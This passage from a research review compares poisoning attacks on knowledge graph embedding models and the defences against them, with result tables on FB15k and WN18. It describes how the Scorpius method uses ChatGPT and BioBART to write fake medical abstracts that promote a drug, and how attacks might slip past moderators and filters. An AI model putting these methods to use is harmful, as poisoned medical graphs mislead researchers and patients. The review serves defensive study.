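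The table shows MRR for 100 targets drawn from the 500 test facts that the model scored as most plausible. RATA's budgets are percentages of the older attacks' total risk.

| Model and graph | Clean | Zhang and colleagues | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15k | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| DistMult, FB15k | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
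| TransE, WN18 | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| DistMult, WN18 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With about 80% of the risk, RATA did as much damage as the attack of Zhang and colleagues. It was less successful on targets that the model already scored as implausible, where a 70% budget on FB15k did not lower MRR. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the facts related to an implausible target are implausible too, so adding them uses up the budget quickly.

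The comparison has no random control, and it limits total risk but does not equalise the number of additions. RATA may therefore have added many more facts than the attacks it matched, and a moderator could notice the volume. As written, the algorithm also needs the target's score after retraining for every attempt, which means 100 retrainings per target. Banerjee and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the attacker must be able to query the scores of models trained on poisoned graphs.

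### Paths of believable facts

*MaSS* tries to make a model predict a chosen false fact by adding an "indicative path", a chain of facts from which the model should infer the false one, such as the two triples that link Karl to Bob through Acme. It searches for paths that achieve this, satisfy semantic constraints and preserve the model's normal behaviour on other queries.

According to the theory behind *MaSS*, the plausibility of the facts on the path determines how often the attack succeeds. The two methods work differently, which may explain the apparent conflict with CRIAGE's estimate, in which plausible facts have little effect. CRIAGE is designed to displace one vector, whereas a path works only if the model comes to score both premises as true and has learned the rule that connects them. The benefit of plausibility must still have a limit, since a model that already scored both premises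 as certain would probably have predicted the conclusion without the attack.

This theory may also explain why the composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues did no better than random additions on FB15k-237. Their rule for choosing the linking entity favoured the least plausible chains, the opposite of what *MaSS* recommends. *MaSS* reports successful attacks on the same graph and on six embedding models in total. The goals differ, though, because *MaSS* promotes a false fact and Bhardwaj's group tried to demote a true one. Rerunning the composition attack with plausible linking entities would show whether the choice of entity was the problem.

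### Additions away from the target

Someone who doubts a prediction about Karl and Joe will probably check only the recorded facts about those two. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an indirect attack that adds facts about other entities and relies on training to spread their effect to the target.

1. The attacker calculates how Karl's vector should move, as in the direct attack.
2. The attacker follows a path of recorded facts from Karl to another entity, called the proxy, and calculates how each entity on the path should move to draw the previous one in the right direction.
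3. The attacker ranks possible false facts about the proxy by how well they would move it, using the same benefit score as in the direct attack.

Suppose the attacker wants to move Karl's vector by (−1, −2), and the graph contains the fact (Karl, works_with, Maria), where works_with has the vector (1, 1). Under DistMult, Maria's vector should then move in the same direction, so the attacker looks for false facts about Maria that would move it that way.

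Maria's movement has less effect if Karl appears in many other facts, because those hold his vector in place. The path score therefore subtracts a penalty from the benefit score η:

path score = η − λ · log[(n₁ + n₂ + …)/K + max(n₁, n₂, …)]

K is the number of steps to the proxy, each n is the number of recorded facts about an entity along the path, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula includes the maximum because one very well-connected entity can block the effect. For K = 3 and entities with 10 and 20 facts, the logarithm is log 30, or 3.4. If the second entity has 500 facts instead, it is log 670, or 6.5.

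However, the experiments used only K = 1. The printed sum then has no terms, and if the target entity is counted instead, its number of facts is the same for every path that starts from it. The results therefore give little evidence of whether the penalty helps choose good paths.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the defender's work grows exponentially with distance from the entity being checked. If Karl is an average entity in FB15k-237, checking him means reading about 38 facts. Checking his neighbours as well means reading about 1,400, and going one step further means reading about 55,000, less any overlap. In WN18RR, the same three checks cover only about 4, 16 and 64 facts.

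This argument applies to a defender who starts from a prediction and works outwards. But Wikidata's patrollers review edits as they arrive, so they would see a false fact about Maria as easily as one about Karl. Indirect additions also give the attacker more candidates to search. In FB15k-237, 38 possible proxies with 3.44 million candidates each give about 131 million candidates one step from Karl. Even with random sampling, choosing indirect additions took an average of 14.04 seconds per target, compared with 3.36 for direct ones.

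The indirect attack also needs many more added facts. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8 direct or 60 indirect additions per target on FB15k, and 6 direct or 20 indirect on WN18. The table gives the targets' MRR, including results for TransR (a variant of TransE) and RESCAL (which represents each relation as a full matrix).

| Model and graph | Clean | Random, direct | Chosen, direct | Random, indirect | Chosen, indirect |
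|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15k | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| TransR, FB15k | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| RESCAL, FB15k | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| TransE, WN18 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| TransR, WN18 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| RESCAL, WN18 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

On FB15k, 60 indirect additions did about as much damage as 8 direct ones, but both did little. Chosen additions never lowered MRR more than 0.03 below the random control, and random additions sometimes raised MRR by 0.03 on WN18, so differences of this size could be noise. On WN18, the direct attack was clearly stronger. Six direct additions halved TransR's MRR, while 20 indirect ones lowered it by less than a quarter.

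The larger budget also weakens the claim that the attack is harder to detect. Attacking 100 targets on FB15k takes up to 6,000 false facts, and a patroller who catches a few of them might look for the rest.

### Writing a text instead of a triple

Many graphs are built by software that extracts facts from documents, so an attacker may not need to edit the graph directly. Yang, Xu and colleagues studied this with a graph extracted from the abstracts of 3.8 million medical papers. In their scenario, someone who wants to promote a drug uploads a fake paper to a preprint server, and the extraction software later collects it.

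The attacker wants a false link between a drug and a disease to look plausible, so the simplest attack is to add that link. The rule against adding decoys does not apply here. Adding such links directly raised the share of drugs ranked first for the disease from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%. DistMult and ComplEx were more vulnerable than ConvE.

A direct link is also the easiest for a defender to notice, so the Scorpius system considers other links nearby. It collects 20 entities around the drug and 20 around the disease. These form at most 1,560 ordered pairs, few enough to score every link between them that passes the type rule. Scorpius gives each link two probabilities, one based on an influence function and one on the link's plausibility under the model, and chooses the link with the highest product. For example, a link with 0.40 for influence and 0.01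 for plausibility (product 0.004) loses to one with 0.10 and 0.20 (product 0.02).

Scorpius then writes the abstract in three steps:

1. It finds a real sentence from which the extraction software has derived the same relation, and replaces the names in it. One example describes pregabalin as "a selective elastin inhibitor".
2. ChatGPT expands the sentence into a full abstract.
3. BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites the abstract while preserving the words that the software needs to extract the false link.

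Adding one fake abstract to 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The extraction software takes a majority vote when sentences suggest different relations between two entities, but if no real paper links the pair, there is no other relation to outvote the fake one.

Even crudely forged abstracts often caused extraction methods to extract a false link. The researchers took real abstracts, swapped in the names of an unconnected drug and disease, and ran four extraction methods on the altered text. Every method extracted the false link for at least 30% of 2,000 drug-disease pairs, and for at least 20% when a language model had also replaced 60% of the words.

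The attack did more damage to a graph built from preprints than to one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs were more resistant, and rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones, which fits with sparse benchmark graphs being more vulnerable.

An attacker could also alter existing documents. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes an attack, TKPA, that makes small changes to the texts from which a language model's graph is built. It reports that these changes can significantly corrupt the graph and evade existing detection methods.

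### Defences tested against chosen additions

In 2021 Banerjee and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied defences against attacks on knowledge graphs. The Scorpius study has since provided one of the few tests of a filter against additions chosen to get past it. The filter scores each extracted link for credibility and removes suspicious ones before the completion model uses the graph. The test was demanding because the attacker knew the filter and considered only links that would pass.

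At low and medium thresholds, the promoted drugs still rose substantially in the rankings. A high threshold reduced the effect, but it also removed many real links and made the model's predictions worse. All of Scorpius's links had also passed the type rule, so its results show how much damage false links can do even with a type check in place.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge the abstracts, and 78.2% of the fake ones passed even a strict version of this test. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current language models are better at both writing text and spotting problems in it, so this figure is weak evidence of how many fakes would pass with newer models.

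### Detection tested on random errors

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to look for errors in a knowledge graph. They took 100 random facts from the graph, added one false fact next to each, and retrained DistMult. They then estimated how deleting each neighbouring fact would change the original fact's score, and flagged the neighbour that supported it least.

| Method | Random subject and relation | Random subject, same relation |
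|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Lowest plausibility score | 16% | 26% |
| CRIAGE | 42% | 55% |

The plausibility score did poorly, probably because the model had already trained on the planted errors and learned to rate them as plausible. A moderator should therefore score a new fact before it enters the training data.

CRIAGE's percentages depend on knowing that each neighbourhood contains exactly one error. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 neighbourhoods contain one. Flagging one fact in each of the 1,000 would catch five or six errors at best and wrongly flag more than 990 genuine facts.

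The planted errors were also random, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not try to detect CRIAGE's own additions. Those additions might be easier to find, because an attacker chooses a fact that lowers the target's score. Deleting that fact should raise the score, and the method flags the fact with the lowest signed effect. But the defender would have to run the check on the targeted prediction, which is one missing fact among millions.

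Another approach is to train a model to tolerate errors. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, add random noise to the entity vectors during training and teach the model to predict the noise. TuckER is a model that combines the vectors through a shared table of weights. Under strong noise at test time, its MRR on FB15k-237 fell to 0.141 after ordinary training but only to 0.286 after the new training.

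They also calculate a certified radius, the distance an entity's vector can move without changing the correct prediction:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is a lower bound on how often the model answers correctly under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ. If p is 0.5 or less, there is no guarantee. Denoising barely raised TuckER's average radius, from 0.520σ to 0.526σ. Only a quarter of the test facts had any guarantee with either kind of training.

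This certificate doesn't cover poisoning. It limits how far a vector may move after training, but an added triple moves many vectors during training, and the formula doesn't limit how far they move. The training method and the certificate also deal with random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the direction.

### Guarantees from voting

A guarantee against poisoning has to cover training. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) provides one for graph classifiers and recommender systems. It creates many random versions of the graph, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote of their predictions. If the winning answer has a large enough lead, a limited number of added nodes and links cannot change it. At an hour per model, 1,000 models would take about six weeks to train on one machine.

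Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), applies a similar idea to knowledge graphs. It combines predictions from random subgraphs, derives a certified radius against poisoning, and measures how often attacks succeed with and without the defence.

In a simple example of such a guarantee, each model trains on a random 10% of the triples, and 70% of the models rank Joe first while 30% rank Bob first. One false fact appears in the training data of about 10% of the models, so it can switch at most about 10% of the votes and make the result 60 to 40. Joe still wins whichever fact the attacker adds, so the defender doesn't need to search the possible additions. Two false facts could produce a tie.

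But each model learns from far less data. With a tenth of the triples, the average entity appears in about four facts in FB15k-237 and in fewer than one in WN18RR, so many entities in WN18RR would be missing from most subgraphs. Larger subgraphs would help the models but weaken the guarantee. If each contained half the triples, a single false fact could affect half the votes, enough to reverse a result of 70 to 30. The guarantee therefore hurts model performance most on sparse graphs, where added facts have done the most damage.

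## How do additions compare with deletions in cost and effect?

In most studies that tested both, deletions did more damage per edit than additions and took less time to choose. The gap is very large for single edits on sparse graphs and small on dense ones. It comes partly from how a graph supports its predictions and probably also from how poorly the known attacks search the possible additions.

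### The first comparison

Zhang and colleagues chose deletions in 2019 with a variant of their benefit score:

benefit of deleting = f(Karl now, r′, o′) − λ₁ · f(Karl after the move, r′, o′)

With the DistMult vectors used earlier and λ₁ = 1, the recorded fact (Karl, works_with, Joe) scores 4 now and −2 after the attacker's intended move, so deleting it has a benefit of 6. The model rates the fact as plausible, so the fact probably helps hold Karl's vector in place, and it would counteract that move.

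The attacker could make more additions than deletions per target, with 8 compared with 4 on FB15k and 6 compared with 1 on WN18. The table shows the targets' MRR.

| Model and graph | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15k | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TransR, FB15k | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
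| RESCAL, FB15k | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| TransE, WN18 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| TransR, WN18 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| RESCAL, WN18 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

On WN18, one chosen deletion did more damage than six chosen additions for all three models. With RESCAL, the deletion left 5% of the correct answers in the top ten, compared with 57% after the additions and 72% in the clean model. On FB15k, four deletions lowered MRR by 0.06 or 0.07 more than random ones did, while eight additions lowered it by at most 0.03 more than the random control did.

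Results on WN18 may exaggerate the effect of a single deletion. The graph contains pairs of inverse relations, so the best clue to a missing fact is often its recorded inverse. An attacker who deletes that one triple removes most of the evidence. But deletions had equally large effects in later experiments on WN18RR, which has no such pairs.

Deletions were also faster to choose. On a laptop, the attack took an average of 0.13 seconds per target to select deletions and 3.36 seconds to select additions, about 26 times as long. It scored every possible deletion but only a random sample of the additions, so the ratio would have been far larger without sampling.

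### One edit per target

In the paper on instance attribution, Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed one edit per target for both additions and deletions, which makes the comparison fairer. All targets started with an MRR of 1.00. The table shows the MRR after a random edit near the target, the MRR after the most damaging attack they tested, and the difference between the two.

| Model and graph | Random deletion | Best deletion | Margin | Random addition | Best addition | Margin |
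|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
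| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

For DistMult on WN18RR, the best deletion lowered MRR by 75% and the best addition by 11%. On FB15k-237, the best deletion lowered it by 44% and the best addition by 39%. Random edits of either kind lowered MRR by about 34% on FB15k-237, so choosing edits carefully accounted for roughly 10 percentage points of the drop for deletions and 4 or 5 for additions.

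Even these small margins are slightly inflated, because the table shows the best of about ten attacks, chosen after the results were known. By a rough calculation, the difference between two averages over 100 targets on FB15k-237 has a standard error of about 0.035. A margin of 0.03 or 0.04 for one model could therefore be due to chance, although the additions beat the control for all four models.

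Deletions also pushed correct answers further down the list than additions did. After the best deletions for DistMult on WN18RR, 16% of the correct answers were still first and MRR was 0.25. The displaced answers must have had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.11, equivalent to ninth place. The same calculation for the best additions gives 0.5, or second place. An investigator who reads the model's top five suggestions would find most of the answers that additions displaced but miss many of those that deletions displaced.

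There was no such difference on FB15k-237, where answers displaced by random deletions, chosen deletions or chosen additions all had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.3.

Having few candidates doesn't guarantee a good choice. Gradient Rollback, a tool for explaining predictions that Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried as an attack, tracks how each training triple changed the model during training. On WN18RR, its deletions did less damage to DistMult than random ones, leaving an MRR of 0.95 compared with 0.87. The researchers thought it failed because it doesn't account for the target when estimating influence. For TransE, the most damaging deletions on both graphs came from the 2019 benefit score, which had failed on DistMult. The researchers suggested that the score suits TransE because it works by subtraction and TransE is an additive model.

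Their additions took little more time to choose than their deletions. The only extra step is the quick search for a replacement entity.

An attacker who can delete facts could also check the choice of deletion by retraining the model, since a typical target on WN18RR has only about eight recorded facts nearby.

### Why random edits seem to do damage

One arbitrary edit near a target should not lower a model's MRR by a third, as it appeared to on FB15k-237. Most of that drop came from retraining itself and from the flawed filter that Betz and colleagues found.

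Retraining probably has this effect because the researchers chose targets that one particular run ranked first. Suppose that, of 1,000 test facts, a model ranks 150 first in every training run and each of another 200 in half of the runs. One run then ranks about 250 first, and an experimenter takes these as the targets. In the next run, the 150 stay first but only about 50 of the other 100 targets do, so a fifth of the targets lose first place without any attack. About 50 facts outside the target set rise to first place, so Hits@1 over the whole test set stays at about 0.25 and the drop appears only among the targets.

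This is an inference, but two studies of random seeds support it. *Link Prediction or Perdition* trained each model five times with different seeds. On FB15k-237, the standard deviation of MRR never exceeded 0.002. Yet for most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to about 60% of the test queries or fewer.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, retrained six models on four graphs and kept the runs whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's. For 8% to 39% of the test queries, one of these models placed the correct answer among its top few and another did not. The researchers also prove that less accurate models can disagree in this way on more queries, which fits with the larger drops on FB15k-237, where accuracy is lower than on WN18RR.

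Neither study measured exactly what happens to an attack's targets. The 60% figure covers all queries, including those the model answers wrongly and probably with little confidence, so correct first-place answers should be more stable. They clearly are on WN18RR, where DistMult's targets had an MRR of 0.99 after retraining even though predictions across the whole graph vary greatly. Many of those targets have their reverse in the training graph, which gives every run the same strong clue.

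TransE was the most stable model in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, giving the same top answer for at least 80% of queries. This may be why random edits on FB15k-237 also reduced its performance the least.

Fixing the random seed would not remove the problem. Varying just one of the initial vectors, the order of the triples, the choice of synthetic negatives or the random switching-off of parts of the model during training caused about as much disagreement as varying all four together. Changing only the type of GPU had an effect of the same size. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their models on a shared cluster with three types of GPU, so some of their clean and poisoned models may have differed only because they were trained on different types.

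Zhu and colleagues reduced the conflicts by 66% to 78% by voting across several retrained models. An experimenter could similarly measure small effects more reliably by averaging over several retrainings. But voting would not protect the owner of a poisoned graph, because every model would be trained on the same false facts.

The flawed filter may also have made deletions look more effective in the one-edit comparison, because deleting (Karl, affiliated_with, Maria) returned Maria to the ranking, where she could rank above Joe. Attacks that look for facts similar to the target are especially likely to choose such triples.

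The effect is limited because Maria competes with Joe only when the model has to name Karl's affiliates. She can push Joe to second place there, but the correct answer on the other side stays first, so the target's average reciprocal rank falls only to 0.75. The flaw therefore can't explain an MRR of 0.25 on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, it could explain the whole margin of 0.10 if about 40% of the chosen deletions had this effect and none of the random ones did.

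### What a deletion removes

A deletion removes evidence that the model uses, while an addition leaves that evidence in place and has to outweigh it. Bhardwaj and colleagues attributed the large effects on WN18RR to its sparsity. When a prediction depends on only a few recorded facts, losing one can overturn it. Zhang and colleagues also used graph density to explain why FB15k is more resistant.

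The results for random deletions fit this account. For DistMult on WN18RR, the best deletion lowered MRR by 0.75 and a random one by 0.13, about a sixth as much. That is roughly what would happen if each target depended on one crucial fact among about six nearby, and a random deletion removed it about one time in six. Adding a random false fact lowered MRR by only 0.01. On FB15k-237, random deletions and random additions had almost the same effect, which suggests that few targets there depend on a single fact.

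A simplified model illustrates the effect of density. Suppose the target's plausibility depends on one number in Karl's vector. Each supporting fact pulls that number towards 1, regularisation pulls it towards 0, and a false fact pulls it towards −1. If all the pulls act like springs of equal strength, the number settles at the average of the values they pull towards. With four supporting facts and no false fact, it settles at 4/5.

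| Supporting facts | Clean | After one deletion | After one false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

More supporting facts protect the target against both additions and deletions. In this model, the false fact does at least as much damage as the deletion, but in the experiments additions did less. Real additions must therefore be weaker than the model assumes.

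An addition can have less effect than a deletion, partly because a false fact rarely pulls Karl's vector in exactly the direction that does the most damage. Training can also fit a false fact without moving Karl's vector much. If the attacker adds (Karl, works_with, Bob), the model can raise that triple's score by moving Bob's vector instead. This is easiest when few other facts constrain Bob's vector, as is usual in a sparse graph. A deletion removes the support that the deleted fact provided, however the other vectors move.

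Besides removing support for the target, deleting a triple may lead training to use it as a synthetic negative. Suppose the target is (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) and the graph contains its reverse, (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl), and (Joe, affiliated_with, Maria). DistMult gives the target and its reverse the same score, say 6. While the reverse is in the graph, it adds only 0.002 to the binary cross-entropy loss, and training keeps its score high.

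If the attacker deletes the triple containing Karl, training can recreate it as a false example by replacing Maria with Karl in the remaining triple. A false example with a score of 6 adds 6.0 to the loss, so training lowers its score, and the target's score falls with it. This effect follows from how training works, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure how much of the damage it causes.

### Equal budgets across a whole graph

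*Mind The Margins* (Memariani et al., November 2026) compares the effects of additions and deletions on the whole test set at equal budgets. It sorts triples by how clearly the model separates them from competing answers, to find out which matter most to the model.

The separation margin of a triple is its score minus a boundary:

margin(s, r, o) = score(s, r, o) − b(s, r)

The boundary b(s, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores of all entities that the training graph does not record as an answer to (s, r, ?). Suppose that only 1% of the entities not recorded as Karl's affiliates score above 2.5. The boundary is then 2.5, and if (Karl, affiliated_with, Maria) scores 4, its margin is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Different relations produce different ranges of scores, so the margin compares each triple only with other possible answers to the same query.

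On FB15k-237, about 145 entities score above the boundary for a typical query, so a triple with a positive margin may still rank far below first.

For deletions, the researchers took triples from five bands of the sorted list, from the lowest margins to the highest. For additions, they kept the subject and relation of a recorded triple and replaced its object with an entity from one of five corresponding bands of the list of unrecorded answers. They tested budgets from 2% to 10% of the training triples on seven graphs and six models, with random edits as a control.

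The published tables give results only for the strongest of the six strategies for each combination of model, graph and budget. The table below shows the median of these results over the six models at the 10% budget, as a percentage of the clean model's MRR. CoDEx-S is a small subset of Wikidata.

| Graph | Occurrences per entity | Largest drop, deletions | Largest drop, additions | Largest gain, additions |
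|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 285 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Kinship | 206 | 15.2 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| UMLS | 97 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| FB15k-237 | 43 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| CoDEx-S | 36 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| WN18RR | 4.5 | 19.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Deletions did more damage than additions in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and graph at this budget. The exception was Keci, a model that uses Clifford algebra, on NELL-995-h100, where the two did nearly equal damage.

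In this experiment, damage does not increase steadily as graphs get sparser. Deletions did the most harm on UMLS, which is dense, and relatively little on NELL-995-h100, which is almost as sparse as WN18RR. The budget probably explains why these results differ from those of targeted attacks. A single deletion removes a quarter of the facts about an average entity in WN18RR but less than 3% in FB15k-237. A budget of 10% removes about a tenth of the facts per entity on either graph, so sparse graphs are no longer especially vulnerable.

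Reporting only the strongest strategy exaggerates the effects, as in the group's study of plausibility scores. Even if the margins were uninformative, at least one of the five bands would beat the random control about five times in six.

Keci lost 60.9% of its MRR on FB15k-237 after 10% deletions but only 12.3% after 8% deletions. The same 60.9% loss appears when other models' scores determine the edits, so this extreme result probably comes from the random control, which doesn't depend on any scores.

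The differences in damage between bands are better evidence that the margins matter. The most harmful deletions usually came from the middle bands. Memariani and colleagues give the same explanation as they did for plausibility scores on dense graphs, that removing triples at either extreme would affect the model little. The most harmful additions were usually those with the lowest margins, as the CRIAGE estimate would predict.

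### Additions that improve the model

Some additions raised MRR, usually those with the highest margins. A triple that the model already rates highly may be a true fact missing from the graph, and adding a true fact gives the model more correct data to learn from. DistMult's MRR rose by up to 11.4% on CoDEx-S, but gains of 1% or 2% could be noise because each is the best of six results. Deletions rarely raised MRR, and those gains were small.

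The gains were larger when the researchers chose the additions with an ensemble of other models, a setting meant for attackers who can't see the target model's scores. On WN18RR, ComplEx gained up to 24.7% from additions chosen with the ensemble, compared with 15.1% from those chosen with its own scores. The median gain at the 10% budget rose from zero to 7.5%.

The gain may come partly from test facts leaking into the training data. The selection rule excludes only triples already in the training graph, so some of the added triples could be test facts. If another model ranks a test fact highly and the researchers add it, the target model trains on a fact it will later be tested on. Adding the triples that the target model itself ranks highest would help less, because they are already near the top of its ranking. Removing test facts from the candidates would show how much of the gain remains.

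The ensemble was also useful for choosing damaging edits. At the 10% budget on WN18RR, its deletions lowered MRR by a median of 29%, compared with 20% for deletions chosen from the target model's own scores. For additions, the drops were 9% and 7%. An attacker who didn't know the model's scores was therefore at no disadvantage on this graph.

These results also matter to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, because the additions that the model scores as most plausible are the least likely to damage it overall and may even improve it. Deletions don't pose this problem, because every recorded triple was plausible enough for somebody to enter it.

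### Where additions have the advantage

Some attackers can add facts but can't delete them. Somebody who uploads a fake medical paper can add a link to a graph built from the literature, but can't withdraw the real papers that support another link. On Wikidata anyone can do both, but in the sample described earlier, editors reverted removals about three times as often as insertions.

For some targets, deleting any single fact also does little, because several facts support the prediction. An attacker can also run out of deletions by removing every fact about an entity. Someone who wants a false fact to look true may find few recorded facts that count against it, but there are millions of possible additions in its favour.

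Better additions can also narrow the gap with deletions. The symmetry attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR by 0.29 more than random additions did. That margin is nearly three times that of the best addition in their attribution paper and almost half that of the best deletion. The comparison is loose because the symmetry attack made two additions per target and its targets started anywhere in the top ten, not only in first place.

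In the untargeted attack by Zhao and colleagues, additions did more damage than deletions to some models. With a budget of 10% on WN18RR, their rule-guided additions lowered DistMult's MRR by 38%, while their deletions lowered it by 15%. In *Mind The Margins*, with the same budget, graph and model, the strongest deletions had a similar effect, lowering MRR by 18%, but the strongest additions lowered it by only 3.6%.

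The two studies trained their models differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but two unrelated ways of choosing deletions gave similar results, while the effect of additions varied tenfold with how the attacker chose them. Memariani and colleagues changed only the object of a recorded triple, whereas Zhao and colleagues' corrupted rules could join any two entities that were two links apart. The weak effect of additions in most experiments may therefore reflect the search methods more than the damage a false fact can do.
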